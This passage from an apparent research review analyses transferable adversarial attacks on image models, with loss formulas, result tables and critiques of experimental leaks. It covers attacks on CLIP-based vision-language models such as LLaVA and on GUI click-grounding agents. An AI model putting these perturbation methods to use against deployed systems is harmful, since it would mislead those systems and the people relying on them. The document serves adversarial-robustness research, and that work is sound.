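| Attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Features of the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
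| Features of the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The patch-token attack came close to the specialised attack on both tasks. The classification loss also damaged segmentation severely, even though the attacker didn't use the segmentation model. Both tasks used the PascalVOC dataset and involved the same kinds of object, so the change of task was fairly mild.

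Pulfer and colleagues also attacked image search, captioning and question answering. The search score on easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6 with the smallest DINOv2 model. They attacked only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. The model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers.

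The label-free loss no longer had an advantage when the victim used a different encoder. Pulfer and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss under three optimisers, using iBOT as the surrogate and larger perturbations. The table gives the victims' classification accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack. SIA applies random transformations to the image during the attack.

| Optimiser and loss | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
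|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, features | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD, classification | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM, features | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| MI-FGSM, classification | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA, features | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA, classification | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

The classification loss transferred better with PGD and MI-FGSM, while the feature loss transferred better with SIA. The choice of optimiser affected transfer far more than the choice of loss. All four encoders learned without labels, but the classification models built on them had the same categories, which may have favoured the classification loss.

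An attack can fail to transfer even when the victim was fine-tuned from the surrogate's weights. A feature attack on the original DINOv2 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0.2% when the encoder was unchanged. Under the same attack, accuracy was 10.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and 92.4% after training the whole encoder. Shared starting weights are therefore a less complete explanation for BIA's success on bird classifiers, although BIA's perturbations were larger and may survive more retraining.

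### One pattern for many uses

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, looked for a single perturbation that would disrupt any classifier or search system built on an encoder. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to produce this universal pattern. For image $i$, let $s_j$ be the cosine between its perturbed features and the clean features of image $j$. The main loss to minimise is

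$$\log \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. Minimising it moves the perturbed features away from their own image and towards those of other images. If all features $g$ have length one and the small effect of keeping that length is ignored, the direction is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \ne i} q_j (g_j - g_i), \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{m \ne i} e^{s_m/\tau}}.$$

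This gradient has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, with images in place of classes. The directions available to the attack depend on how the images in the batch differ, so it can disturb a feature that no class head uses.

AdvEncoder adds a second loss that increases the change in the image's fine detail. If the filter that extracts this detail is linear, this loss depends only on the perturbation, not on the encoder. A third loss limits the perturbation's size.

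Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from 14 training methods on four datasets at a budget of 10. One of the methods, SupCon, uses labels to treat images of the same class as matching pairs. Its encoder was the easiest to attack after training on CIFAR-10, with an average success rate of 88.4%, and the hardest after training on ImageNet, with 66.9%. Training with labels had no consistent effect on an encoder's vulnerability.

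To compare AdvEncoder with earlier universal attacks, Zhou and colleagues added a class head to the encoder for those attacks. The average success rate over six ImageNet encoders, with STL-10 as the downstream task, was 45.8% for the label-dependent UAP, 48.8% for Fast Feature Fool and 56.3% for AdvEncoder. Fast Feature Fool doesn't need labels either, so the absence of labels can't explain most of AdvEncoder's lead over UAP. They also found that AdvEncoder still worked after users retrained the whole encoder, unlike the attack on DINOv2.

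### Encoders trained on images and text

CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. It needs no fixed list of classes, but its training still includes category information because captions often name the objects in a photograph. Many models that describe images or answer questions about them use CLIP as their image encoder.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) minimised the cosine similarity between CLIP's patch tokens for the clean and perturbed images. It targeted patch tokens because vision-language models usually pass them to the language model and discard the class token. On the captioning model LLaVA-1.5-7B, a perturbation budget of 4 lowered a score for agreement with human captions from 115.5 to 7.1. Attacking only the class token lowered it to 25.5.

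They also gave a condition under which the damage must reach the language model. If a linear layer with weights $W$ connects the two parts, then

$$\|\Delta z_m\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|,$$

where $\Delta z_v$ is the change in CLIP's features, $\Delta z_m$ is the change after the layer, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the least amount by which the layer can stretch any direction. A class head with fewer classes than features has $\sigma_{\min} = 0$, because some feature changes have no effect on its output. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small nonlinear network at this point, and a change in the features need not change the answer.

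Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with APGD (a version of PGD) and an ensemble attack, both of which had access to the whole model and the correct answers. The ensemble attack did more damage than VEAttack on both captioning and questions about text in images, while APGD did more damage only on the questions. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores at the settings from their main tests and the estimated time to attack the full captioning dataset.

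| Attack | Captioning score | Questions about text in images | Captioning time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 37.1 | 1.3 |
| APGD, task-specific | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| Ensemble, task-specific | 3.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| VEAttack, features only | 7.1 | 10.1 | 8.5 |

VEAttack took about a fifth of the ensemble's time, and the same perturbed image can be used for every task. Answers to questions about general photographs were harder to disrupt, and LLaVA's accuracy on them fell only from 74.5% to 38.4%. Mei and colleagues found that the language model gave more attention to the instruction's words in this task than in captioning.

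Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP transferred poorly to other encoders. At a budget of 16, Qwen-VL's captioning score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2. Extra training to resist adversarial examples made CLIP a much better surrogate, with or without class labels. Perturbations from TeCoA, whose extra training used labels, lowered the score to 102.7, and those from FARE, whose extra training did not, lowered it to 101.4. TeCoA's perturbations were stronger against ordinary CLIP, while FARE's were slightly stronger against three models with other encoders.

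### A task with no image classes

A graphical user interface (GUI) grounding model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open settings" and outputs the coordinates to click. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround. The screenshots have no class labels, but an attack can still depend on the model's output and the correct answer.

The untargeted attack, MissClick-U, calculates an expected value for each coordinate digit from the digit probabilities, combines these values into an expected click position, and maximises its squared distance from the correct position. The representation attack used for comparison does not use the click position and maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed image features. The table gives the percentage of attacked screenshots on which the model clicked outside the correct element, at a perturbation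 budget of 16.

| Surrogate | Victim | Representation attack | MissClick-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | OS-Atlas | 58.45 | 75.07 |
| UGround | UGround | 42.21 | 72.93 |
| OS-Atlas | UGround | 14.16 | 17.01 |
| UGround | OS-Atlas | 54.72 | 38.56 |

MissClick-U was stronger than the representation attack whenever the attacker had full access to the victim model. The representation attack transferred better from UGround to OS-Atlas and slightly worse in the other direction. Ran and Zhao also tested cross-entropy on the coordinate text, the closest counterpart to the usual classification loss. With full access, it succeeded on only 37.91% of screenshots for OS-Atlas and 27.07% for UGround. They report no untargeted transfer results for it.

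The victim model seems to matter as much as the loss here. Feature perturbations computed on UGround fooled OS-Atlas 54.72% of the time and UGround itself 42.21% of the time, while those computed on OS-Atlas rarely fooled UGround. With only two models, the experiment can't show whether UGround is a better surrogate or OS-Atlas is an easier victim.

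## Attacks that combine class information with feature losses

Removing labels from an attack has not reliably improved its transfer, and some attacks instead add class information to a feature loss. These attacks help show whether class information itself harms transfer or whether the harm comes only from how cross-entropy uses it.

### Class scores as weights on features

A plain feature distance such as NRDM's treats every feature as equally worth disturbing. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, uses the true class's logit to choose among them. It measures how strongly each feature in a middle layer affects that logit, averaged over $N = 30$ copies of the image with random pixels removed:

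$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h_\ell}\,(x \odot M_n)$$

Each mask $M_n$ sets about 30% of the pixels to zero, and $C$ scales the result to length one. The attack then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_j \bar\Delta_j\, h_{\ell,j}(x').$$

The attack weakens features that support the class and strengthens those that count against it. Averaging each feature's weight over altered copies of the image removes weights that depend on incidental details. If a feature's weights in three copies are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average to zero, while weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 average to 0.3.

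FIA is label-dependent, but it computes its weights once, from the clean image, and then doesn't use the class head again. Its loss also contains no wrong class to move towards. But some directions still get no signal. At the last layer, the weights would be proportional to $w_y$ whatever the mask, so an attack on the goldfinch would only remove yellow. At a middle layer, a feature that responds to bills gets no weight if it doesn't affect the goldfinch logit, although NRDM could still disturb it.

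Wang, Guo and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. FDA, another label-free attack, weakens features that are above the average at their position and strengthens the rest. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 |
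|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6 | 29.7 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| NRDM | 60.3 | 31.8 | 73.6 | 73.0 |
| FDA | 42.4 | 25.5 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| FIA | 83.5 | 64.9 | 95.7 | 95.3 |

FIA beat both label-free attacks in every pairing, but the settings probably weakened NRDM. In its original tests, which used much larger steps but the same VGG-16 surrogate and budget, NRDM caused errors on about 95% of images on Inception-v3 and 84% on ResNet-152. FIA's error rates were higher than these by less than one point on Inception-v3 and about 11 points on ResNet-152.

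An ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues comes closer to isolating class information. They compared an unweighted feature distance with two weighted losses, one using weights from the clean image alone and the other using the averaged weights. The averaged weights did best by a large margin in every test. The unweighted distance treats increases and decreases in feature values the same way, so the benefit may come as much from the signs of the weights as from their sizes.

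Neuron attribution-based attack (NAA), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, averages the gradient over 30 images that run from black to the original. If $I_j$ is the average gradient of the classifier's output with respect to feature $j$, the loss is

$$\sum_j I_j\,\big(h_{\ell,j}(x') - h_{\ell,j}(0)\big),$$

where $h_{\ell,j}(0)$ is the feature's value for a black image. This value is constant and drops out of the gradient, so in practice NAA differs from FIA mainly in averaging over darker copies instead of masked ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate on a ResNet-152 from 71.6% to 77.1%. On an ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, NAA reached 31.5%, compared with 20.0% for FIA, 8.1% for MI-FGSM and 5.1% for NRDM. Plain feature distances had already done worse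 than cross-entropy attacks against such models in 2018, and class weights seem to correct that weakness.

Both attacks transferred best from middle layers. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues moved NAA to deeper layers of Inception-v3, it became stronger on the surrogate and weaker on other models. The attack used the same label and class score at every layer, so depth affects transfer even when the use of labels doesn't change.

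### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a table of attacks with modified objective functions, all computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16. None is a purely label-free feature loss. ILA is the closest because it increases the feature distance of an existing adversarial example, but that example normally comes from a label-dependent attack. The table below gives success rates in percent for some of these attacks, with three cross-entropy attacks for comparison.

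| Attack | Use of class information | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Cross-entropy | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| ILA | Starting example only | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 |
| FIA | Feature weights | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| NAA | Feature weights | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 |
| RPA | Feature weights | 85.8 | 76.3 | 35.9 |
| BFA | Feature weights | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 |
| MEF | Cross-entropy | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 |
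| OPS | Cross-entropy | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

FIA's advantage over MI-FGSM is much smaller in the benchmark than in its original tests. Wang, Guo and colleagues measured success rates on Inception-v3 of 85.3% for FIA and 57.2% for MI-FGSM with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a gap of 28 points. The gap in the benchmark is 3 points, and FIA does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on the vision transformer. NAA does worse than FIA on VGG-16, and it fooled its own surrogate only 84.7% of the time, so its settings may not have suited ResNet-50.

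How an attack computes its weights matters more than whether it has them. RPA follows FIA but masks patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, which raises success on Inception-v3 from 40.2% to 76.3%. BFA takes its weights from images along the path of an ordinary attack. MEF beats both RPA and BFA on all three victims, and OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and perturbed copies of the image, does better still. A cross-entropy loss can evidently transfer very well between models with the same categories. Every victim in the benchmark has ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the table can't show whether FIA's weights help or hurt against a bird classifier.

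The benchmark also includes TAP, an early feature attack that adds feature distances at every layer and a smoothness term to a classification loss. TAP succeeded on more than 93% of images against VGG-16, far more than FIA or MI-FGSM. The benchmark doesn't test TAP's terms separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Removing one loss at a time

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, tested the terms of a combined loss separately on object detectors. They optimised a camouflage pattern for a car in a driving simulator, with four detectors as surrogates. Their output loss lowers the confidence of every predicted box that overlaps the car, whatever category the detector gives the box. It uses the detector's output and the car's true position, but no class label. Their feature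 loss makes the features inside the car's outline smaller and more uniform, much as dispersion reduction does.

The attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. The table gives success rates in percent. All three versions include a term that keeps the pattern smooth.

| Losses | Surrogates | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
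| Output and feature | 76.81 | 82.08 | 79.99 |
| Output only | 57.91 | 68.75 | 64.93 |
| Feature only | 40.71 | 41.68 | 46.95 |

Removing the feature loss lowered success by over 13 points on the convolutional detectors and over 15 on the transformers, while removing the output loss lowered it by 40 and 33 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feature loss alone gives the optimisation no clear direction. This is consistent with the fact that a feature loss's gradients don't depend on where the decision boundary is. The output loss also has an advantage on this measure of success because it directly lowers the detector's confidence.

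Removing the feature loss lowered the attack's success rate by 19 points on the surrogates, more than on the other detectors. Liu and colleagues argue that the feature loss helps by preventing overfitting to the surrogates, but if so, removing it should have lowered the success rate least on the surrogates. The feature loss seems to have strengthened the attack overall rather than specifically improving its transfer.

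### Class names as text

Another way to add class information is through CLIP, the model trained to match photographs with captions. Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, trained a perturbation generator with phrases such as "a photo depicts cat and dog". For each image, GAMA takes a random selection of these phrases and finds the one whose CLIP text features are least similar to CLIP's features for the clean image. It then trains the generator to do four things to the surrogate's middle-layer features:

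- reduce their cosine similarity to the clean features, as BIA does;
- keep them at least a set distance from the clean features;
- move them towards the text features of the chosen phrase;
- move them away from CLIP's features for the clean image.

GAMA needs the list of classes and a record of which classes appear together, which comes from annotated training images, but it doesn't need a label for each image. The last two aims are odd because they relate the surrogate's features to CLIP's, although the two models learned their features separately. The tenth number in one model's feature vector has no reason to mean the same as the tenth in the other's, so moving the surrogate's features towards CLIP's features for the text "car and bicycle" need not make the image resemble a car or a bicycle.

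Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by comparing CLIP's text features only with CLIP's image features. Their method, PDCL-Attack, does require the true label of every training image. One training step works as follows:

1. Pass an image through the generator and clip the result to the budget.
2. Compute BIA's loss on a middle layer of VGG-16.
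3. Compute CLIP's features $\phi'$ for the perturbed image, and its text features $\tau$ for a phrase containing the true class name.
4. Choose 16 class names at random and keep the text features $\tau^-$ of the one least similar to the clean image.
5. Add the loss below to BIA's loss, and adjust the generator to lower the total.

$$\|\phi' - \tau^-\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ 1 - \|\phi' - \tau\|_2\big)^2$$

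The first term moves the perturbed image towards the wrong class, and the second moves it away from the true one. Once trained, the generator needs neither CLIP nor labels.

CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with the text features for each class, so the text features act like the weights $w_k$ of a class head. PDCL-Attack therefore still uses a kind of class head, but it aims for a distant class, whereas cross-entropy favours the nearest one.

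The true label may have little influence on this loss. All the features have length one, so a distance of 1 means a cosine of 0.5, and the second term is zero whenever the cosine is below 0.5. CLIP's cosines for matching photographs and captions are usually about 0.3. If that also holds here, the second term is usually zero, and the true labels matter mainly in preparing the phrase. The best version replaces "a photo of a" with 16 learned word vectors, which Yang and colleagues trained beforehand on 16 labelled images per ImageNet class.

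They trained all the generators on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. The table gives average accuracy after attack, in percent, for the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers from the BIA tests and for eight ImageNet models.

| Attack | Class information in the loss | Fine-grained | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.85 | 75.63 |
| BIA | None | 51.07 | 42.93 |
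| GAMA | Names of all classes | 48.56 | 40.91 |
| PDCL-Attack, "a photo of a" | True and other class names | 46.69 | 40.35 |
| PDCL-Attack, learned words | True and other class names | 43.91 | 38.60 |

Although PDCL-Attack uses ImageNet's class names, its lead over BIA was larger on the fine-grained classifiers, which have different categories, than on the ImageNet models (7.2 points compared with 4.3). The lead was largest on the ResNet-50 car classifier, where PDCL-Attack reduced accuracy to 22.58% and BIA reduced it to 39.61%. BIA was slightly stronger on the SE-ResNet101 aircraft classifier.

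Some of the differences in the table are small. The fine-grained average ranged from 46.14% to 47.81% when only the wording of the handwritten phrase changed, and that range is almost as large as the gap between GAMA and the simpler version of PDCL-Attack. With the same surrogate and budget, the label-free FACL-Attack had done about as well as PDCL-Attack on these classifiers, and BIA with attention had done better. Neither used CLIP. PDCL-Attack took about 33 hours to train, compared with 12 for plain BIA.

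GAMA's advantage depends on the training data. Aich and colleagues trained their generators on Pascal-VOC, which has 20 classes, with a VGG-19 surrogate. GAMA reduced the average accuracy of the fine-grained classifiers to 60.4%, while CDA reduced it to 67.9% and BIA to 72.4%. GAMA's lead over BIA was 12 points, compared with 2.5 points when Yang and colleagues trained both on ImageNet. CLIP may compensate for a smaller set of images and a surrogate with fewer classes. In the Pascal-VOC experiment, the label-dependent CDA also beat the label-free BIA against victims with entirely different categories.

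These gains can't be credited to class names alone, because CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images and acts as a second surrogate. Training BIA against several ImageNet models also improved its transfer, without any text. In an ablation, Aich and colleagues found that GAMA's text and image losses each strengthened the attack. But the text loss includes the minimum distance from the clean features, which needs no text. A fairer test would train two generators to disturb CLIP's image features, using the same surrogate and images, one with class names and one without.

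## Targeted attacks when the two models have different categories

A targeted attack on a bird classifier must make it predict one particular wrong species, such as curlew. If the attacker's surrogate has no curlew class, the attacker can't compute the usual loss. Cross-entropy towards a target $t$ needs the target's probability $p_t$, and its feature gradient needs the target's class weights $w_t$, but a surrogate without class $t$ has neither. The logit and margin losses have the same problem. A pseudo-label doesn't help because it describes the original image, and the feature distances in NRDM or BIA only specify what to move away from.

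A targeted attack is also much less likely to succeed by chance than an untargeted one. If an attack always fools a victim model with $K$ classes but ignores the target, its average success rate over all possible wrong classes as targets is $1/(K-1)$, or about 0.5% for 200 bird species.

In the three-feature example, a goldfinch has the features $(1, 0.5, 1)$ and a curlew has $(0.5, 0.4, 2)$. Turning the goldfinch into a curlew mostly means lengthening the bill, but the surrogate's outputs for goldfinch, robin and jay don't depend on the bill.

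### Aiming at a related class

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, replaced the missing class with a related one. They passed clean images from each of the surrogate's classes through the victim and recorded its predictions in a correspondence matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \text{share of images from surrogate class } i \text{ that the victim assigns to its class } j$$

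Suppose the attacker sends 100 photographs of lizards to a victim that has no lizard class, and the victim labels 60 of them "snake". The matrix entry for lizard and snake is then 0.6. If no other surrogate class has a higher entry for snake, the attacker uses lizard as the proxy and pushes images towards lizard, hoping the victim will output "snake". This needs some labelled images from the surrogate's classes and a few queries to the victim, but no images from the victim's dataset. The matrices looked similar for victims with different architectures, so an attacker could reuse one victim's matrix to attack another.

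Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of pushing an image towards the proxy. One was a targeted version of MI-FGSM, which uses cross-entropy. The other was their feature distribution attack, which has the same initials as the label-free FDA but works differently. It trains a small classifier at each of several layers $\ell$ to estimate the probability that the features come from the proxy class, then maximises

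$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[\,p(\text{proxy} \mid h_\ell(x')) + \eta\,\frac{\|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|h_\ell(x)\|_2}\right].$$

The attack bypasses the surrogate's class head, but the small classifiers learn from class labels.

Two of the tests used 30 broad groups of five ImageNet classes, with 15 groups for the surrogates and 15 for the victims. In the easier split, the surrogates and victims both had dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder split, the surrogates had all the dogs and the victims had all the cats. A third test used ImageNet surrogates to attack classifiers for Places365, a dataset with 365 scene categories. All attacks had a perturbation budget of 16 and took ten steps.

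With lizard as the proxy, the victims output "snake" for 12.3% of the images under cross-entropy and 56.5% under the feature attack. The table gives average percentages over all pairs tested.

| Relation between the categories | Pairs | Cross-entropy: target reached | Feature attack: target reached | Feature attack: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups, easier split | 11 | 7.3 | 32.5 | 63.5 |
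| Broad groups, harder split | 10 | 5.2 | 21.1 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet and Places365, same category in both | 8 | 3.1 | 43.7 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet and Places365, related categories | 12 | 2.3 | 26.4 | 83.7 |

The feature attack did better when the categories were more closely related. Cross-entropy almost always missed the target, even for the eight categories that exist in both ImageNet and Places365, such as carousel and volcano, so missing classes can't be the only reason it failed. The cross-entropy attack also ran without input diversity and for only ten steps, which is very few for a targeted attack. In the earlier tests of the logit loss, cross-entropy needed input diversity and hundreds of steps to transfer well.

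The averages cover only pairs with strong correspondence, and results varied widely even among those pairs. The victims output "large vehicle" for 65.3% of the images when the proxy was "small vehicle", but for 2.1% when it was "boat". Success also depended on the starting image. The attack towards "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey images and 32% of clothing images.

### Stand-in classes without queries

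*Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry et al., 2020) also steers images towards the surrogate's classes, but without querying the victim. The attack ranks the surrogate's classes for the clean image, picks the one at a chosen rank, and runs PGD towards it. The paper calls the attack "label-blind" because the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's categories or even how many there are. It is still label-dependent, because its loss uses the surrogate's class outputs. The target class applies only to the surrogate, and any error by the victim counts as a success.

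The method assumes that the victim's developer took a public ImageNet network, froze its layers and trained only a new final layer. If the attacker has the same network, a perturbation makes the same change in both models to the features that enter the final layer. Whether the victim makes an error depends only on how its new final layer classifies the changed features.

In the test, the victim classified enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Eighty steps of the attack at a budget of 8 raised its error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, an increase about half as large. The paper gives the shared network as ResNet-50 in one sentence and ResNet-18 in the next, so the two models may not have been identical.

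Stand-ins that the surrogate already ranked highly worked better than unlikely ones. This is consistent with cross-entropy's tendency to push images towards the nearest wrong class, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular answer.

A separate experiment suggests that the class head itself matters little. Abdelkader and colleagues replaced the surrogate's logits with the distances from an image's features to the average features of each class. The surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8, the victim's accuracy was 10.57% under this attack and 11.01% under ordinary PGD. The attack didn't use the class head, but it still needed labelled images to compute the class averages.

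### Matching images of the target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, described the target by a set of images instead of a class number. Their perturbation generator, TTP, learns to make the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images resemble its outputs for images of the target class. Let $p'$ be the softmax of the output for a perturbed image and $q$ the softmax for a target image. The main loss is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

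$$\sum_k p'_k \log\frac{p'_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p'_k}$$

A second loss is the same but uses rotated, cropped or recoloured versions of the source images. A third loss compares how similar the images within each batch are to one another.

TTP's loss doesn't need a target label, but with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, $p'$ and $q$ are probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The second sum has the gradient $p' - q$ at the logits, the same as cross-entropy with $q$ as a soft label. If the surrogate gives the target class a probability near 1 on the target images, this is almost the same as cross-entropy towards the target class.

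The three-bird surrogate can represent a curlew in this way only as a mixture of its own categories: 46% goldfinch, 37% robin and 17% jay. To make a goldfinch match that mixture, the second sum moves the goldfinch's features in the direction $(-0.42, 0.26, 0)$, which leaves the bill unchanged. The first sum has no bill component either. If we instead apply the softmax directly to the three features, the second sum gives $(-0.23, -0.09, 0.32)$, which lengthens the bill.

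TTP works on features in this second way when its surrogate is a self-supervised encoder. Naseer and colleagues tested it with MoCo, a contrastive method, and report higher targeted success than for GAP and CDA, two generators that used label-trained surrogates. TTP also uses a different loss, smooths its perturbations and trains on altered images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the surrogate without labels.

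The choice of training images also depended on category information, because for each target the generator trained on 1,300 ImageNet photographs that someone had sorted into that class. The ten targets in this test were ImageNet classes too, so the experiment doesn't show whether unsupervised features help with a category outside ImageNet.

Between label-trained ImageNet models, TTP's advantage over GAP and CDA depended on the surrogate. At a perturbation budget of 16, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP made ResNet-50 output the target class for 45.9% of images, compared with 15.8% for GAP and 16.2% for CDA. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the attacked model, the rates were much closer, at 81.6% for TTP, 71.7% for GAP and 73.6% for CDA.

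### One example image as the target

Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, specified the target with a single image that the attacker supplies during the attack. Their generator, CD-MTA, takes a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$, and perturbs $x_s$ so that its features resemble those of $x_t$. One trained generator can therefore target any category for which the attacker has an image.

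An encoder $E$ inside the generator computes features for both images. Several blocks then insert the target's features into the source's:

$$z_s \leftarrow \gamma\,\frac{z_s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \beta$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source's features at each position, and small layers compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the target's features. Because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ vary across the image, the result keeps the target's spatial arrangement. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation, which the generator smooths and clips to the budget.

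Training minimises two cosine distances between the perturbed image $x'_s$ and the target image:

$$10\,\big[1 - \cos(h_\ell(x'_s), h_\ell(x_t))\big] + \big[1 - \cos(E(x'_s), E(x_t))\big]$$

The first term uses a middle layer of the surrogate, and the second uses the generator's encoder. This is close to BIA's loss with the sign reversed and a different reference image, so the attack moves towards chosen features instead of away from the original ones. Without the first term, the attack fails almost completely. The second term usually raises the success rate by a percentage point or two, but with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate it raised the rate on one car classifier from 6.08% to 15.59%.

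Labels play a small role in preparing the training data. Gonçalves and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes, kept the 325 images per class with the lowest classification loss, and always paired images from different classes. The surrogate was an ordinary ImageNet classifier trained with labels.

The table compares CD-MTA with two other generators that can switch targets after training. CGNC takes CLIP's text features for the class name as input, while GAKer takes a target image but relies on the surrogate's late features. The values are targeted success rates in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The bird, aircraft and car figures are averages over three victims, and the last column gives the rate for an attack that always fools the victim but ignores the target.

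| Victim's dataset | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA | Target ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Aircraft | 1.8 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 |
| Car models | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| STL-10 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| SVHN (digits) | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 11.1 |

CD-MTA clearly responds to the target on the birds, aircraft, cars, CIFAR-100 and digits. On CIFAR-10 its rate is barely above what an attack could reach by ignoring the target, and on STL-10 CGNC did better. But CGNC's results on the ten-class datasets don't show that it can aim at a new category, because an attack that ignored the target and fooled about 90% of the images would score about 10%.

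On ImageNet and the fine-grained datasets, CD-MTA again worked best with a layer in the middle of the surrogate, where the feature maps have 14 by 14 positions. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the weaker results from the last layers to those layers' bias towards the surrogate's classes.

Matching one image works much better when the victim uses the surrogate's own encoder. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a generator to give every perturbed image the same encoder output as a chosen "threat image" $x_t$. If the match is exact, any class head $F$ on top of the encoder $E$ must give the same answer:

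$$E(x') = E(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; F(E(x')) = F(E(x_t))$$

This holds whatever categories $F$ has. The experiments used encoders from ten training methods, nine of them self-supervised, all trained on CIFAR-10. With a generator also trained on CIFAR-10, classifiers built on the encoders gave the threat image's label to nearly 100% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, 93.35% of STL-10 images and 60.83% of images from a dataset of ten kinds of animals. The gap between these rates and CD-MTA's shows how much easier the task is when the attacker has the victim's encoder, although the experiments differ in many other ways.

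### Information leaks in earlier tests

Gonçalves and colleagues criticise several earlier targeted attacks described as "cross-domain", including TTP. In these attacks, the generator perturbed images from an outside source, such as paintings, but its training loss came from a classifier trained on the victim's dataset. The attacker therefore had access to categories and learned features that should have been unavailable in a cross-domain test.

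One of the attacks they criticise is TTAA, which Wang, Yang and colleagues designed for an attacker without access to the victim's data (*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*). TTAA combines TTP's main loss with a second network that learns to distinguish the middle-layer features of perturbed images from those of real target images. In the cross-domain test, the source images were paintings and the victims were ImageNet classifiers.

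The criticism applies to TTAA, whose training used 1,300 ImageNet photographs of each target class, taken directly from the victim's dataset. Its surrogates were standard classifiers from the software library PyTorch, whose published versions were trained on ImageNet. The results section describes the surrogates as trained on paintings, which doesn't fit the experimental setup. Even if that is right, the target photographs still leaked information.

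With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTAA made DenseNet-121 classify 81.02% of the paintings as the target class. This is evidence that a generator can learn from one kind of image and perturb another, but not that the attack transfers to unknown categories, because the generator learned from the target class.

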